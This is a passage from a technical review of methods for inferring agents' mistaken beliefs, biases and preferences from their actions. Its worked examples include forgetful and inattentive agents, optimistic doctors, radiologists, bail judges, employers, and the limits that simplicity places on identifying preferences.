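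The researchers trained a separate policy for each of eleven values of θ from 0 to 1. With a perfect memory, the agent takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it first gathers several sightings, which makes sense because a single sighting has only a 22% chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting (0.6³). An agent that looks three times in a row has a 37% chance of still remembering at least one sighting at the same point. At θ = 0.7, the agent sets off, forgets and goes back to look again. At θ = 1, it guesses without looking.

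An observer who sees only the agent's observations and actions has to infer both θ and what the agent currently remembers. The number of possible memories grows so quickly that an exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a *nested particle filter*, which represents each uncertain quantity by a collection of weighted guesses called particles. The outer particles are possible values of θ. Each has its own set of inner particles, which are possible memories of an agent with that θ. After every action, the filter does the following:

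1. It updates each possible memory by adding the latest observation and randomly forgetting sightings at the rate θ.
2. It computes the belief that each memory would produce, and the probability that an agent with this belief would have taken the observed action.
3. It gives more weight to memories that made the action probable, and more weight to a value of θ if its memories did so on the whole.

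As a made-up example, suppose an agent goes back to the room with probability 0.9 if it has forgotten the object and 0.05 if it remembers it. We see it go back after three chances to forget. If θ is 0, it must remember, so the probability of going back is 0.05. If θ is 0.4, the probability is 0.72, and if θ is 0.7, it is 0.88. If we first thought the three values equally likely, we would now give them probabilities of 3%, 44% and 53%. This one action almost rules out a perfect memory but hardly distinguishes a poor memory from a very poor one.

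The experiments showed the same pattern. When the true value of θ was 0.4, the filter gave substantial probability to both 0.4 and 0.6 for a while before settling on 0.4. Averaged over all values of θ, the error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps the estimate was off by less than 0.01 on average. Since the possible values were 0.1 apart, the filter must nearly always have found the right one.

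These conditions were favourable because the true θ was always one of the eleven candidates, the filter used the correct model of forgetting, and it already had the policy an agent would follow for each candidate θ. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that people forget in more complicated ways than this model describes.

They then used the filter in a simulated assistant that is given the goal's location but has to infer how forgetful its user is. At every step, the assistant can do nothing, remind the user of something seen earlier for a small penalty, or suggest an action for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories (θ up to 0.3) mostly alone. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and suggestions, including reminders shortly before they had to choose an arm. For users with θ of 0.9 or above, it relied more on suggestions, because these users would probably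 forget a reminder at once.

The results show that the inferred θ can guide the choice of help, but the users' reactions were also simulated. The simulated users always believed reminders and accepted a suggested action whenever they were uncertain enough, while real people might ignore both.

### Overlooking the ice or not minding it

Unlike a forgetful agent, an inattentive one never takes in the evidence. A driver, for example, may fail to notice a patch of ice in plain view and plan as if it were not there. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer from a person's actions what that person tends to overlook.

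They assume that people plan with a simplified picture of the situation, called a *construal*, which contains only some of the objects present. Someone overtaking on a motorway needs to think about the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside. A good construal contains few objects, since each one takes effort to think about, but still leads to a plan that works well in reality. The model adds a bias, λ, towards or against noticing each type of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may not.

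A driver who crosses ice may not mind it, or may have overlooked it. In the researchers' simple driving game, a car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways, and a driver who hits a traffic cone loses 10 points. Suppose there is a cone on each side of the ice, so a driver who crosses it loses 4 points on average, while one who goes round loses 3 extra points. A driver who notices the ice and dislikes hitting cones will go round. A driver who dislikes hitting cones just as much but overlooks the ice will cross it, expecting to carry straight on.

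Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver has noticed everything, so it has to use the driver's rewards to explain why the driver crossed the ice. A bonus of more than 1 point for driving on ice would explain it. But a driver who wanted that bonus would sometimes go out of the way to collect it, which a driver who has not noticed the ice has no reason to do.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two explanations on 100 drives by a simulated driver with a bias against noticing ice. They gave inverse reinforcement learning the correct rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust how random and short-sighted the driver was. Even the best-fitting driver was much more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

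The researchers chose this layout to show that a reward-only explanation can fail, so the result does not show how often such explanations fail. A more flexible set of bonuses, with a separate one for each patch, might also have fitted these drives better, but it would be a strange account of what anyone wants and of little use on a different road.

They next simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the biases from 125 drives each. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. The formula for attention explains why. If a driver is deciding only whether to include one object, the probability of including it is:

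P(notice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔV − 1 + λ)))

ΔV is the number of points the driver gains by taking the object into account, and the 1 is the effort of thinking about it. For a cone that the driver would otherwise hit, ΔV is 10. Changing λ from −5 to −15 then lowers the probability of noticing the cone from 98% to less than 1%, which clearly changes the driver's behaviour. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and also misses out on the 100 points for reaching the goal, so ΔV is about 200. The driver is then practically certain to notice the car whether λ is −50 or 50, so behaviour reveals almost nothing about the bias.

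So if attention works this way, the biases that could do the most harm are the hardest to detect. The formula is best read as a description of where a driver's attention tends to end up, rather than of the steps that lead there, because nobody can work out how bad it would be to overlook a car without first noticing it.

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues took ten traffic scenes from a public dataset from Waymo, the driverless-car company. They chose scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merging onto a motorway, where failing to notice the right vehicle can cause a crash. A driver trained by reinforcement learning controlled one car, and the others repeated their recorded movements. On each simulated drive, the driver could take account of only one other vehicle. In one scene, a driver who noticed the vehicle ahead went round it, much as a driver who could see everything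 did, but one who noticed only a vehicle behind drove straight on and crashed.

The researchers simulated 215 drivers whose tendency to notice a vehicle depended, in different ways, on its position, its heading and whether it was getting closer. Twelve minutes of driving, split into 80 nine-second drives, was enough to recover each driver's tendencies reliably. Ordinary driving might well require more, since for most of a journey, which other cars a driver has noticed makes little difference to what the driver does.

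The test simulated both the biases and the driving, so it did not involve any human driver's biases. The model also sets at the start of each drive what the driver will notice, so it cannot represent someone who notices the ice partway through.

### What the methods need to know

All four methods infer something about how an agent misjudges its situation, but they need a lot of input from an analyst first.

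| Method | Rewards | How the world works | What the agent could see | Nature of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring believed dynamics | Known for several tasks | Real dynamics known; believed dynamics inferred | The full state | One wrong T, the same in every task |
| Inverse rational control | Inferred, within a given form | Structure known to analyst and agent; the agent's numbers inferred | Clues recorded by the analyst, or perceptions reconstructed from the true states | Wrong numbers in a correct structure |
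| Nested particle filter for memory | Known | Known to analyst and agent | Observations recorded by the analyst | A given type of forgetting; its rate inferred |
| Attention-aware inverse planning | Known | Known to analyst, and to the agent for whatever it notices | Every object in the scene | A given list of features that affect attention; their strengths inferred |

Only inverse rational control infers rewards and beliefs together, and in the foraging task this allowed an error in one to hide an error in the other. The other methods avoid this problem by assuming the rewards are known. That is reasonable in a game with a score, but much less so for a doctor, because the hospital may want to find out how bad the doctor thinks it is to miss an illness.

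With every method, the analyst also has to choose in advance which kind of bias to look for. Suppose a driver crosses a patch of ice and slides into a cone. The driver may have believed that ice is not slippery, forgotten the patch or not paid attention to it, and the method for each of these biases would return a number that fits. To tell the explanations apart, the analyst would need to see the driver in other situations. A driver who thinks ice is safe will cross it anywhere. A forgetful driver will avoid a patch just seen but may cross one that has been out of sight for a while. An inattentive driver will tend to cross ice where a slip would do little harm and avoid it next to parked cars. A sign that reads "ice ahead" might help the forgetful or inattentive driver, but it would not help the driver who thinks ice is safe, who already knows the ice is there.

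## Misread evidence or a lower standard of proof

The doctor who thinks the test misses only 20% of ill patients clears anyone with two negative results in a row. A colleague who knows the true error rates but is content to clear patients at 65% confidence does the same. The same behaviour could therefore come from misreading the evidence or from accepting a lower standard of proof. An analyst who treats the doctors' rewards as known rules out a lower standard of proof, and one who assumes their beliefs are correct rules out misread evidence.

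It is easy to allow for both explanations. Choosing between them takes an extra assumption or a different kind of data.

### The closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* gives the example of Beth, who takes an unnecessarily long route to a vegetarian cafe. The short route passes a donut shop, and the long one passes a noodle shop that is closed today.

If Beth knows the neighbourhood perfectly, her walk has few explanations. She may enjoy walking, be erratic, or be avoiding the donut shop because she knows she would give in and go inside. But if she did not know that the noodle shop was closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. If so, an analyst who ignores this possibility will wrongly conclude that the cafe was her first choice.

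Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its initial beliefs, its preferences, how noisy its choices are and how steeply it discounts later rewards. They use Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every combination of these. In their model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Such a person can sincerely plan to walk past the donut shop and then go in.

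The model's conclusions about Beth's beliefs and her tastes depend on each other. If she was almost certain that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the model can't infer from her walk whether she likes them.

The researchers showed this walk to 40 people without telling them what the walker knew, and asked them to explain it. Another 31 people saw a walk that ended at the farther of two donut shops. One of them suggested that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". For both walks, the three kinds of explanation that people found most plausible, out of four, were also the model's top three. People and the model both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above problems of self-control.

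In another experiment, the walker ate donuts on two trips and took the long route to the cafe on a third. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 participants thought so too. Both figures are close to 50%, so they hardly establish what the walker likes, but they show that neither the model nor the participants simply counted how often the walker chose each place.

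An agent can also learn while someone is observing it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the rewards of an agent that acts poorly at first and improves with experience. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees in this setting, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### How optimism tilts a model

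Evans and colleagues left the agent's preferences open. In *inverse bounded rational control* (IBRC), a method from Jarrett and colleagues, the analyst instead specifies what the agent ought to be pursuing and infers how the agent falls short of it.

One of the faults it looks for is optimism, which has a simple form when the agent can see the state. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent an optimist as someone who inflates the probability of good outcomes:

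T_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

The expression in square brackets is the value of ending up in s′, and ω sets the strength of the bias. Suppose a fair coin is flipped and heads is worth one point more than tails. An agent with ω = 1 acts as if the probability of heads were 73%. An agent with ω = 0 is unbiased, and one with a negative ω is pessimistic.

In IBRC the agent can't see the state and isn't sure how the world works either. It begins with a neutral spread of probability, σ₀, over possible pairs of T and O. When it considers an action, it leans towards the pairs that would make that action pay off:

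σ(T, O | b, a) ∝ σ₀(T, O) × exp(K(b, a, T, O) / β)

K is the value the agent would expect from action a, at belief b, if that T and O were correct. A small β means a lot of optimism. (This β is unrelated to the β of softmax choice.) Suppose a doctor thinks a test is equally likely to be 70% or 80% accurate, and testing would be worth two points more if it were 80% accurate. At β = 2, she acts as if the probability of 80% accuracy were 73%. At β = 1, that probability rises to 88%, and at β = 1,000 it is 50.05%, which is practically neutral.

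"Optimism" is a slightly misleading word for this. An optimistic doctor in IBRC expects her tests to be informative, because an informative test is worth more to her, but she does not necessarily expect patients to be well. Once she has leaned towards a model, she updates her belief on each result by Bayes' rule, so the bias lies in the model rather than the updating. The doctor with the wrong miss rate would fit this description only roughly, because she has the false alarm rate right, while an optimist would tend to underestimate both rates.

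IBRC also infers two quantities. *Flexibility* is how readily the agent departs from a default, such as a clinical guideline, when another action has a higher value. *Adaptivity* is how easily the agent accepts surprising changes in its own beliefs. An agent with low adaptivity incurs a penalty for such surprises, which gives it a reason to stop collecting evidence early. IBRC represents each of the three faults as a number and searches for the values that make the recorded actions most probable.

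### Two positives instead of three

Jarrett and colleagues tested IBRC on simulated doctors. Half of the patients are ill, and each test is 70% accurate for both ill and healthy patients. Each test deducts 1 point, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one deducts 36. Rewards shrink by 5% with every step of delay.

One positive result makes illness 70% likely, two make it 84% likely, and three make it 93% likely. An unbiased doctor waits for the third. Under the stated rewards, declaring the patient ill after two positives earns about 2.9 points on average and testing again earns about 3.2, so a fairly small bias is enough to make a doctor stop at two.

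Two of the simulated doctors do so. One is optimistic (β = 1.25) and overreacts to the test results. If she treated the tests as 80% accurate, two positives would make her 94% sure. The other weighs the evidence correctly but has low adaptivity and requires less of it.

From 1,000 simulated patient records, IBRC correctly identified the first doctor as optimistic and adaptive and the second as neutral and unadaptive. The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same behaviour. This method assumes the doctor has no bias, so only the rewards can explain why she stops early.

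| | Value of a wrong diagnosis, relative to a correct one |
|---|---|
| Rewards in the simulation | −3.60 |
| Inferred for the optimistic doctor | −2.70 ± 0.31 |
| Inferred for the unadaptive doctor | −2.60 ± 0.29 |

Both doctors have the same rewards as an unbiased doctor, but judging by these figures, they seem slightly and about equally careless about mistakes. A hospital that relied on the figures would warn both about the seriousness of a wrong diagnosis, although the first needs to learn how accurate the test is.

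Many different rewards can fit the same behavior, so a bias can easily be mistaken for a difference in rewards. An unbiased doctor who always took the best action would stop after two positives for any penalty between about 11 and 32 points. Inverse reinforcement learning could presumably return a narrower range because the simulated choices were slightly noisy, and the noise reveals how close each decision was.

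It is less obvious how IBRC separated the doctors. When a test is equally accurate in both directions, one positive and one negative result cancel out, however accurate a doctor believes the test to be. A doctor who always believed the test was 80% accurate and one with a lower threshold could both stop whenever one kind of result was two ahead of the other, and no record would distinguish them. In IBRC, however, an optimist's model of the test shifts with her current belief, so results need not cancel exactly, and this may have made the doctors' records different enough to separate them. The simulation also favoured IBRC, because the analyst had the right rewards and the doctors' behaviour came from the same equations that IBRC inverts.

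Chan, Critch and Dragan measured how much assuming the wrong type of bias harms inference. They simulated people with several biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and tried to infer what each person wanted. Assuming that a biased person made only random errors was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming random errors.

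They also found that a bias can make a person's goals *easier* to infer, if the observer knows about it. In one of their examples, short-sighted drivers reveal whether they like speed, because those who do start to overtake on the right and those who don't stay put. Far-sighted drivers merge and stay in lane whatever speed they like.

### Optimism by group of patients

Jarrett and colleagues also applied IBRC to the decisions about MRI scans that Hüyük and colleagues had studied with INTERPOLE. They deducted 1 point for each scan and awarded 2.5 points once the doctor became more than 90% certain of any diagnosis. They then estimated β for all patients and for three groups with a higher risk of dementia, one of which carries the gene variant ApoE4. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula for σ, gives the extra weight that a doctor with this β puts on a model of the world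 worth one point more than another.

| Patients | Estimated β | Extra weight on the better model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
| With ApoE4 | 601.74 | 0.17% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.11% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

The researchers conclude that doctors are significantly less optimistic about the three risk groups, and least optimistic about patients over 75. There is little evidence for the second claim. The three large values of β look far apart, but they all describe a doctor with no noticeable optimism. With so few points at stake, a doctor with a β of 600 would act almost exactly like one with a β of 2,000, so one could hardly tell them apart from the records.

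The contrast between 3.86 and the rest could be real, but the estimates have no error bars, and there are no estimates for men, younger patients or patients without the gene variant. It is also unclear whether the pattern fits medical knowledge, as the researchers suggest. A risk factor makes dementia more likely, but it doesn't obviously make a scan less informative, which is what lower optimism means here.

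IBRC also uses the same reward of 2.5 points for everyone. If doctors consider an early diagnosis more valuable for some patients than for others, IBRC would have to attribute any resulting difference in scans to optimism, flexibility or adaptivity. The clinician who objected to INTERPOLE because doctors order these scans to rule out other illnesses would object to this analysis for the same reason.

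### Has the analyst assumed half the answer?

Critics could fairly object that IBRC avoids confusing beliefs with preferences only because the analyst sets the preferences in advance. If a doctor considers a wrong diagnosis 2.6 times as important as a correct one, an analyst who enters 3.6 will infer a bias that the doctor does not have.

Jarrett and colleagues reply that the reward is something the analyst specifies, not an assumption about the doctor. They want to ask how far someone's behaviour departs from a given standard, and a hospital can often state its standard, such as how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed illness. The inferred optimism is then an "as-if" description, not a claim about what the doctor actually thinks. They add that the analyst has to make some such choice, because without any assumptions about an agent, nothing can be inferred from its behaviour.

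This is a good defence of IBRC as a way of describing and comparing behaviour. A hospital can legitimately say that a doctor behaves like someone who meets its standard but overrates her tests. But that doesn't mean better information about the tests would change what she does. If her values differ from the hospital's, she will accept the true accuracy and carry on as before.

The researchers do recommend checking, as a safeguard, that a model with the chosen rewards still predicts the agent's actions well. IBRC passes this check on the MRI data, scoring 0.77 on a common measure of predictive accuracy. But two methods that infer rewards, one of which estimates T and O jointly with the rewards, scored 0.78 and 0.79, and INTERPOLE scored 0.81. IBRC's probabilities were somewhat better calibrated than those of the two methods that infer rewards, but all these explanations pass the check, so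 it cannot show which of them is right.

### Radiologists

Economists ask the same question about doctors, judges and employers. They usually try to answer it from data, such as outcomes, rather than by assuming a reward.

*Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, uses outcomes to divide a person's performance into two numbers. One, written d′, measures how well the person can tell two kinds of case apart, with 0 for guessing. The other, the criterion, measures how far the person leans towards one answer. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* applies the theory to six examiners who classified tumours of a salivary gland as benign or malignant. The best examiner had a d′ of 2.52, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy for someone who leans neither way. The weakest had 0.83, or about 66%. The two weakest examiners were the only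 ones who leaned towards "malignant".

This requires knowing the truth about every tumour. In ordinary practice, different doctors also see different patients, so a doctor who diagnoses more illness may just have sicker ones. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, address the second problem by using cases assigned to radiologists more or less at random. Each radiologist then gets a similar mix of patients, so differences between their diagnoses must come from the radiologists.

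The usual way to interpret such differences is to assume that everyone is equally skilled and only preferences vary. We can test this assumption by comparing how often each radiologist diagnoses pneumonia with how often that radiologist misses it. Among equally skilled radiologists, those who diagnose it more often should miss fewer cases, because they use a lower threshold. If two radiologists diagnose it equally often but one misses more cases, they must differ in skill.

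The study covers more than four million potential cases of pneumonia. According to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, differences in skill account for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu claim only that skill and preferences "may be partially identified", meaning that the data narrow down both but may not determine either exactly.

But a radiologist's skill doesn't show whether their beliefs are accurate, since one who reads X-rays poorly may know it and one who reads them well may still be overconfident. Both studies separate how good the evidence is from where a doctor draws the line, but neither number shows *why* the doctor draws it there. A radiologist may diagnose pneumonia readily because they fear missing it or because they overestimate how common it is. The two doctors who clear patients after two negative tests would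 also look identical, since they use the same test, clear the same patients and make the same mistakes.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that a person's trade-off between two kinds of mistake is easier to infer from uncertain cases than from clear ones, and that an observer can sometimes determine it exactly even if the person does not decide optimally. For example, a cautious doctor and a relaxed one make the same decisions about patients who are plainly ill or plainly healthy, so an observer needs to see how they handle borderline patients to learn how much evidence of illness each requires before acting.

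### Bail judges

Rambachan looks for decisions that no threshold could justify. When judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, a main concern is whether the defendants will come back to court. Judges may weigh a missed court date against time in jail differently, and they may notice things in the courtroom that nobody records. Rambachan's test allows for any such weighting and private information.

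Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have missed court dates before, and 40% of them fail to appear. The judge also detains some defendants with no such history, at most 30% of whom would have failed to appear. Detaining some of the first group and releasing the same number of the second would reduce missed court dates without jailing more people. This is true however much the judge dislikes jailing people, so the judge must be ranking the two groups' risk incorrectly.

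The test needs two more things. The first is an upper limit on the share of detained defendants who would have missed court if released, since nobody observes this. Judges receive cases more or less at random, so a lenient judge's cases can be used to set this limit for a stricter judge. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 18% of all the judge's defendants are released and miss court. Even if the remaining 10% would all have missed court too, the total could not exceed 28%. A strict judge with a similar mix of defendants releases 60%, and 6% of all this judge's defendants are released and miss court. Detained defendants who would have missed court are therefore at most 22% of the strict judge's defendants. Since 40% are detained, at most 55% of the detained would have missed court.

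The second ingredient is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that certain facts about a defendant affect the judge's prediction but not how much the judge minds a mistake. Race may affect both, so Rambachan compares only defendants of the same race and assumes that a history of missed court dates affects only the prediction. Rambachan proves that mistakes are impossible to detect without both this restriction and a limit on the missing outcomes. Without the restriction, a different threshold for every kind of defendant could explain any pattern of decisions, and without the limit, the judge might have had perfect private information.

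A similar check could identify the doctor with the wrong miss rate. She would test a patient again after a single negative result. Yet after a long run of mostly alternating results, she may clear a patient who, by the true rates, is no more likely to be healthy. Her colleague who accepts 65% confidence would never do this. But the first doctor may simply be tired of testing. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume, as another exclusion restriction, that the number of tests already done does not affect her standards.

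Rambachan estimates that from 2008 to 2013, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. The figure is a lower bound because a judge can have biased beliefs without ranking two groups in the wrong order. The test shows only that either the judge's beliefs or the exclusion restriction must be wrong, so Rambachan repeated it with several different restrictions.

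The judges tended to see less difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants than there was, and their clearest mistakes concerned defendants at the two extremes. Rambachan therefore estimated what would happen if an algorithm made decisions in place of the judges who made such mistakes. Using it only for defendants at the extremes never made the results worse, and improved them by up to 20% on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. Using it for all of these judges' decisions could make the results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight detention received. When judges depart from the algorithm on the remaining defendants, they may be acting on their values or on something they saw in court.

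### Employers

In hiring, Bohren and colleagues show exactly how a belief can stand in for a preference. In their model, an employer sees a noisy score for each applicant, such as an interview mark, and combines it with a belief about the applicant's group. The employer hires anyone whose score is at least:

s = u + (τ/η)(u − μ)

Here u is the productivity the employer requires, and μ is the average productivity it expects from the group. The parameter τ is how tightly the employer thinks productivity clusters around that average, and η is how precise it thinks the score is. If u is 60, μ is 50 and τ/η is 1, an applicant needs a score of 70.

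Suppose applicants from another group need a score of 80 to be hired. The employer may hold them to a higher standard (u = 65), expect less of them on average (μ = 40), or consider their scores less informative (τ/η = 2). Any one of these would give a cut-off of 80. Bohren and colleagues use the term *isodiscrimination curve* for the combinations of beliefs and preferences that have the same effect on hiring. Hiring decisions can identify the curve, but not which combination on it explains them.

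Of the 105 papers on discrimination covered in one review, nearly half tried to test whether the discrimination came from preference or belief. A common method is to compare how employers treat two groups with how productive the groups are, and to attribute to preference any difference in treatment that productivity doesn't explain. This works only if employers know how productive the groups are.

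Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment to see what happens when they don't. Some participants, the "workers", answered a series of questions. Others, the "employers", saw profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles listed country, gender and age, along with details such as favourite films, but not how many questions the worker had answered correctly, which determined what an employer earned from hiring that worker.

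Employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, and women lower wages than men. The Americans had done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference was not statistically significant. The women had done worse than the men, by much more than the difference in wages. The usual method would therefore indicate a dislike of Americans and also of men, even though employers offered men more than women.

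The researchers had also asked employers how well they thought each group had done. Employers believed Americans had done much worse than Indians, and women only slightly worse than men. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the apparent preference for Indians became a slight preference for Americans. Mistaken beliefs also explained a large part of the wage gap between men and women.

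Asking people what they believe may not settle the matter if dislike of a group produced the belief. So the researchers told employers how well each group had actually done and asked for ten more wage offers. Someone who was misinformed should change their offers, while someone rationalising a dislike probably would not. The offers moved significantly toward the facts. This is the same experiment as telling the doctor the test's true miss rate.

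When nobody can ask or inform the employers, Bohren and colleagues suggest giving them several scores of the same kind for each applicant. With n scores, the ratio τ/η shrinks to τ/(nη), so beliefs about the group matter less, the required standard u matters more, and any gap that remains after many scores reflects preference. In the example above, the cut-off was 70 for one group and 80 for the other. With ten scores, the first group's average score has to reach 61. The other group's has to reach 62 if the employer expected less of them, and 66.5 if the employer held them to a higher standard.

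This would not work on the doctor with the wrong miss rate, because she would make the same mistake in reading each further test result. An analyst who expected more tests to cancel out her beliefs would see her keep clearing ill patients and conclude that she did not care.

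## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even when the analyst's model is right, more records of the same kind may not settle the question. An analyst could know that the doctor who assumes the wrong miss rate updates by Bayes' rule and stops at fixed thresholds, watch her treat a million patients, and still not know whether she requires 90% confidence.

### Four doctors who act alike

As before, the doctor's log-odds of "healthy" start at zero, rise by 1.099 with each negative result and fall by 0.693 with each positive one. She stops when they reach 2.197 or -2.197.

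Suppose we halve all these numbers. A negative result now adds 0.549, a positive one subtracts 0.347, the thresholds are at 1.099, and the starting point is still zero. Whatever results come in, the running total is half what it was, so it reaches the halved threshold at the same test.

The halved numbers describe a possible doctor, who believes that the test misses 28.6% of ill patients and wrongly flags 50.5% of healthy ones, and who stops at 75% confidence. This second doctor trusts the test less than the first does but also needs less confidence to stop, and the two differences cancel out for every possible series of results. Other multipliers work just as well.

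| Multiplier | Believed miss rate | Believed false alarm rate | Confidence required | Margin of negatives needed once told the true rates | Negatives in a row needed if 80% of patients are healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 22.9% | 98.8% | 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 28.6% | 50.5% | 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 33.5% | 55.9% | 63.4% | 2 | 0 |

The records show that all four doctors stop when the evidence is worth two negative results, and that they give a positive result 63% of the weight of a negative one. From these two facts, an analyst can predict everything the doctors will do with this test and these patients, but cannot tell how sure any of them is.

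If the hospital tells the doctors the true error rates and they keep their standards, their behaviour will change, as the fifth column shows. An analyst who can't run this experiment needs other information.

If we knew that the doctor had the false alarm rate right, we could infer the miss rate the doctor believes, provided the records include both positive and negative results. With a false alarm rate of 40%, a doctor who believes the miss rate is also 40% gives positive and negative results equal weight. One who believes it is 30% gives a positive result 81% as much weight as a negative one, and one who believes it is 20% gives it 63% as much. We can work out this ratio, and so the believed miss rate, from mixed records but not from records with only negative results.

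Patients with a different known risk can also help the analyst tell the doctor from the rival. Suppose the doctor also works at a screening clinic where she knows that 80% of patients are healthy. If she requires 90% confidence there too, she will test each patient at least once, while the rival who requires 75% will clear them all without a test. This works because the analyst can compare the clinic with the hospital. The clinic's records alone would be enough only if the analyst knew that the doctor required the same confidence for both diagnoses. Otherwise, different thresholds for the two diagnoses could offset the different starting point.

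Noise in the doctor's choices can also help distinguish her from the rival who requires 75% confidence. Suppose the log-odds of stopping are 32 times the difference between confidence and threshold, as in the INTERPOLE simulations. The doctor then stops after one negative result 0.8% of the time and after three 89% of the time, while the rival does so 2.4% and 94% of the time. Changing the rival's noise level can't make both figures match, because the first would require a multiplier of 41 and the second a multiplier of 23.

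But this depends on the noise having exactly that form. If the chance of stopping depended on the distance from the threshold in log-odds, the analyst again could not tell the first doctor from a rival with half the noise without knowing how noisy the first doctor was. It would be risky to base a conclusion about someone's beliefs on such a fine detail of how people make mistakes.

### Beliefs and what is at stake

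Adding the same number to the doctor's starting point and to both thresholds also leaves her actions unchanged. A doctor who starts out 80% sure that each patient is healthy, and who needs 97% confidence to declare a patient healthy but only 69% to declare one ill, will act just like the first doctor. The second doctor is more optimistic about patients but also more worried about missing an illness.

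Economists know a general version of this problem as *state-dependent utility*. Someone who maximises expected utility compares actions by multiplying the utility u of each outcome by the probability p of the state that produces it, then adding up the results. We can replace p with any other probabilities q, as long as both give every state some chance, if we also adjust the utilities:

Σₛ p(s) u(a, s) = Σₛ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] u(a, s)

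The two sides are equal for every action a, so the person makes the same choices whether p or q describes what they believe.

Suppose a woman thinks that her paralysed husband has a 50% chance of recovering, and money would be worth twice as much to her if he did. She would pay up to $67 for a bet that pays $100 if he recovers. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thought his chance was 67%.

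The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, they behave as if they had a unique set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we require that utility not depend on the state of the world. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this uniqueness doesn't come from the person's choices.

An observer also cannot fully check the requirement by watching someone choose. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that choices can show whether *some* state-independent utility fits them, but not whether that utility is the person's actual one. In the example, a belief of 67% and a constant value of money fit the woman's bets perfectly.

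The assumption that utility is state-independent is doubtful in many of the areas where people's beliefs matter most. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) lists insurance, legal judgments, property and medicine. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) reports one defence, which is that the assumption is only a convention for separating tastes from probabilities. The convention is adequate for predicting bets, but the resulting probabilities may not be what the person believes, so they are of little use to a hospital that wants to correct a doctor's mistake.

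Some richer kinds of data do separate beliefs from utilities. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that an observer can recover both from the random variation in a person's choices, if the observer sees those choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One source is enough if the observer knows how its signals relate to the state. But the doctor's choices depend on how she *thinks* test results relate to illness, so an analyst who used the test's true error rates would arrive at the state-based explanation again.

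The problem is also less severe for some people who don't maximise expected utility. The economist Mononen proves that, in many models of how people respond to ambiguous risks, an observer can identify both utilities and beliefs from choices. The observer still has to know that such a model is the right one.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

In the examples so far, the analyst knew how the person reasoned, apart from a few numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without knowing this. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and other biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would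 do in every situation and only wants to know which planner and reward function produce that behaviour.

Every reward function is compatible with a person's policy, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and produces the same actions. An observer who picks one of these reward functions and maximises it to help the person can't rule out a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

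Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the observed actions.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and always takes the most rewarding action.
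- The person hates everything they do, and always takes the least rewarding action.

If a planner and reward function fit a policy, we can compute the policy by feeding the reward function to the planner, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. Each of the absurd explanations adds only a few lines of code to a program for the policy, which makes them all about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

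Even if we exclude these, we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation and have the planner reverse it back, which again adds only a few lines. So the explanation that a doctor wants to diagnose patients correctly and is fairly good at it is about as simple as the explanation that the doctor wants to misdiagnose them and is terrible at it.

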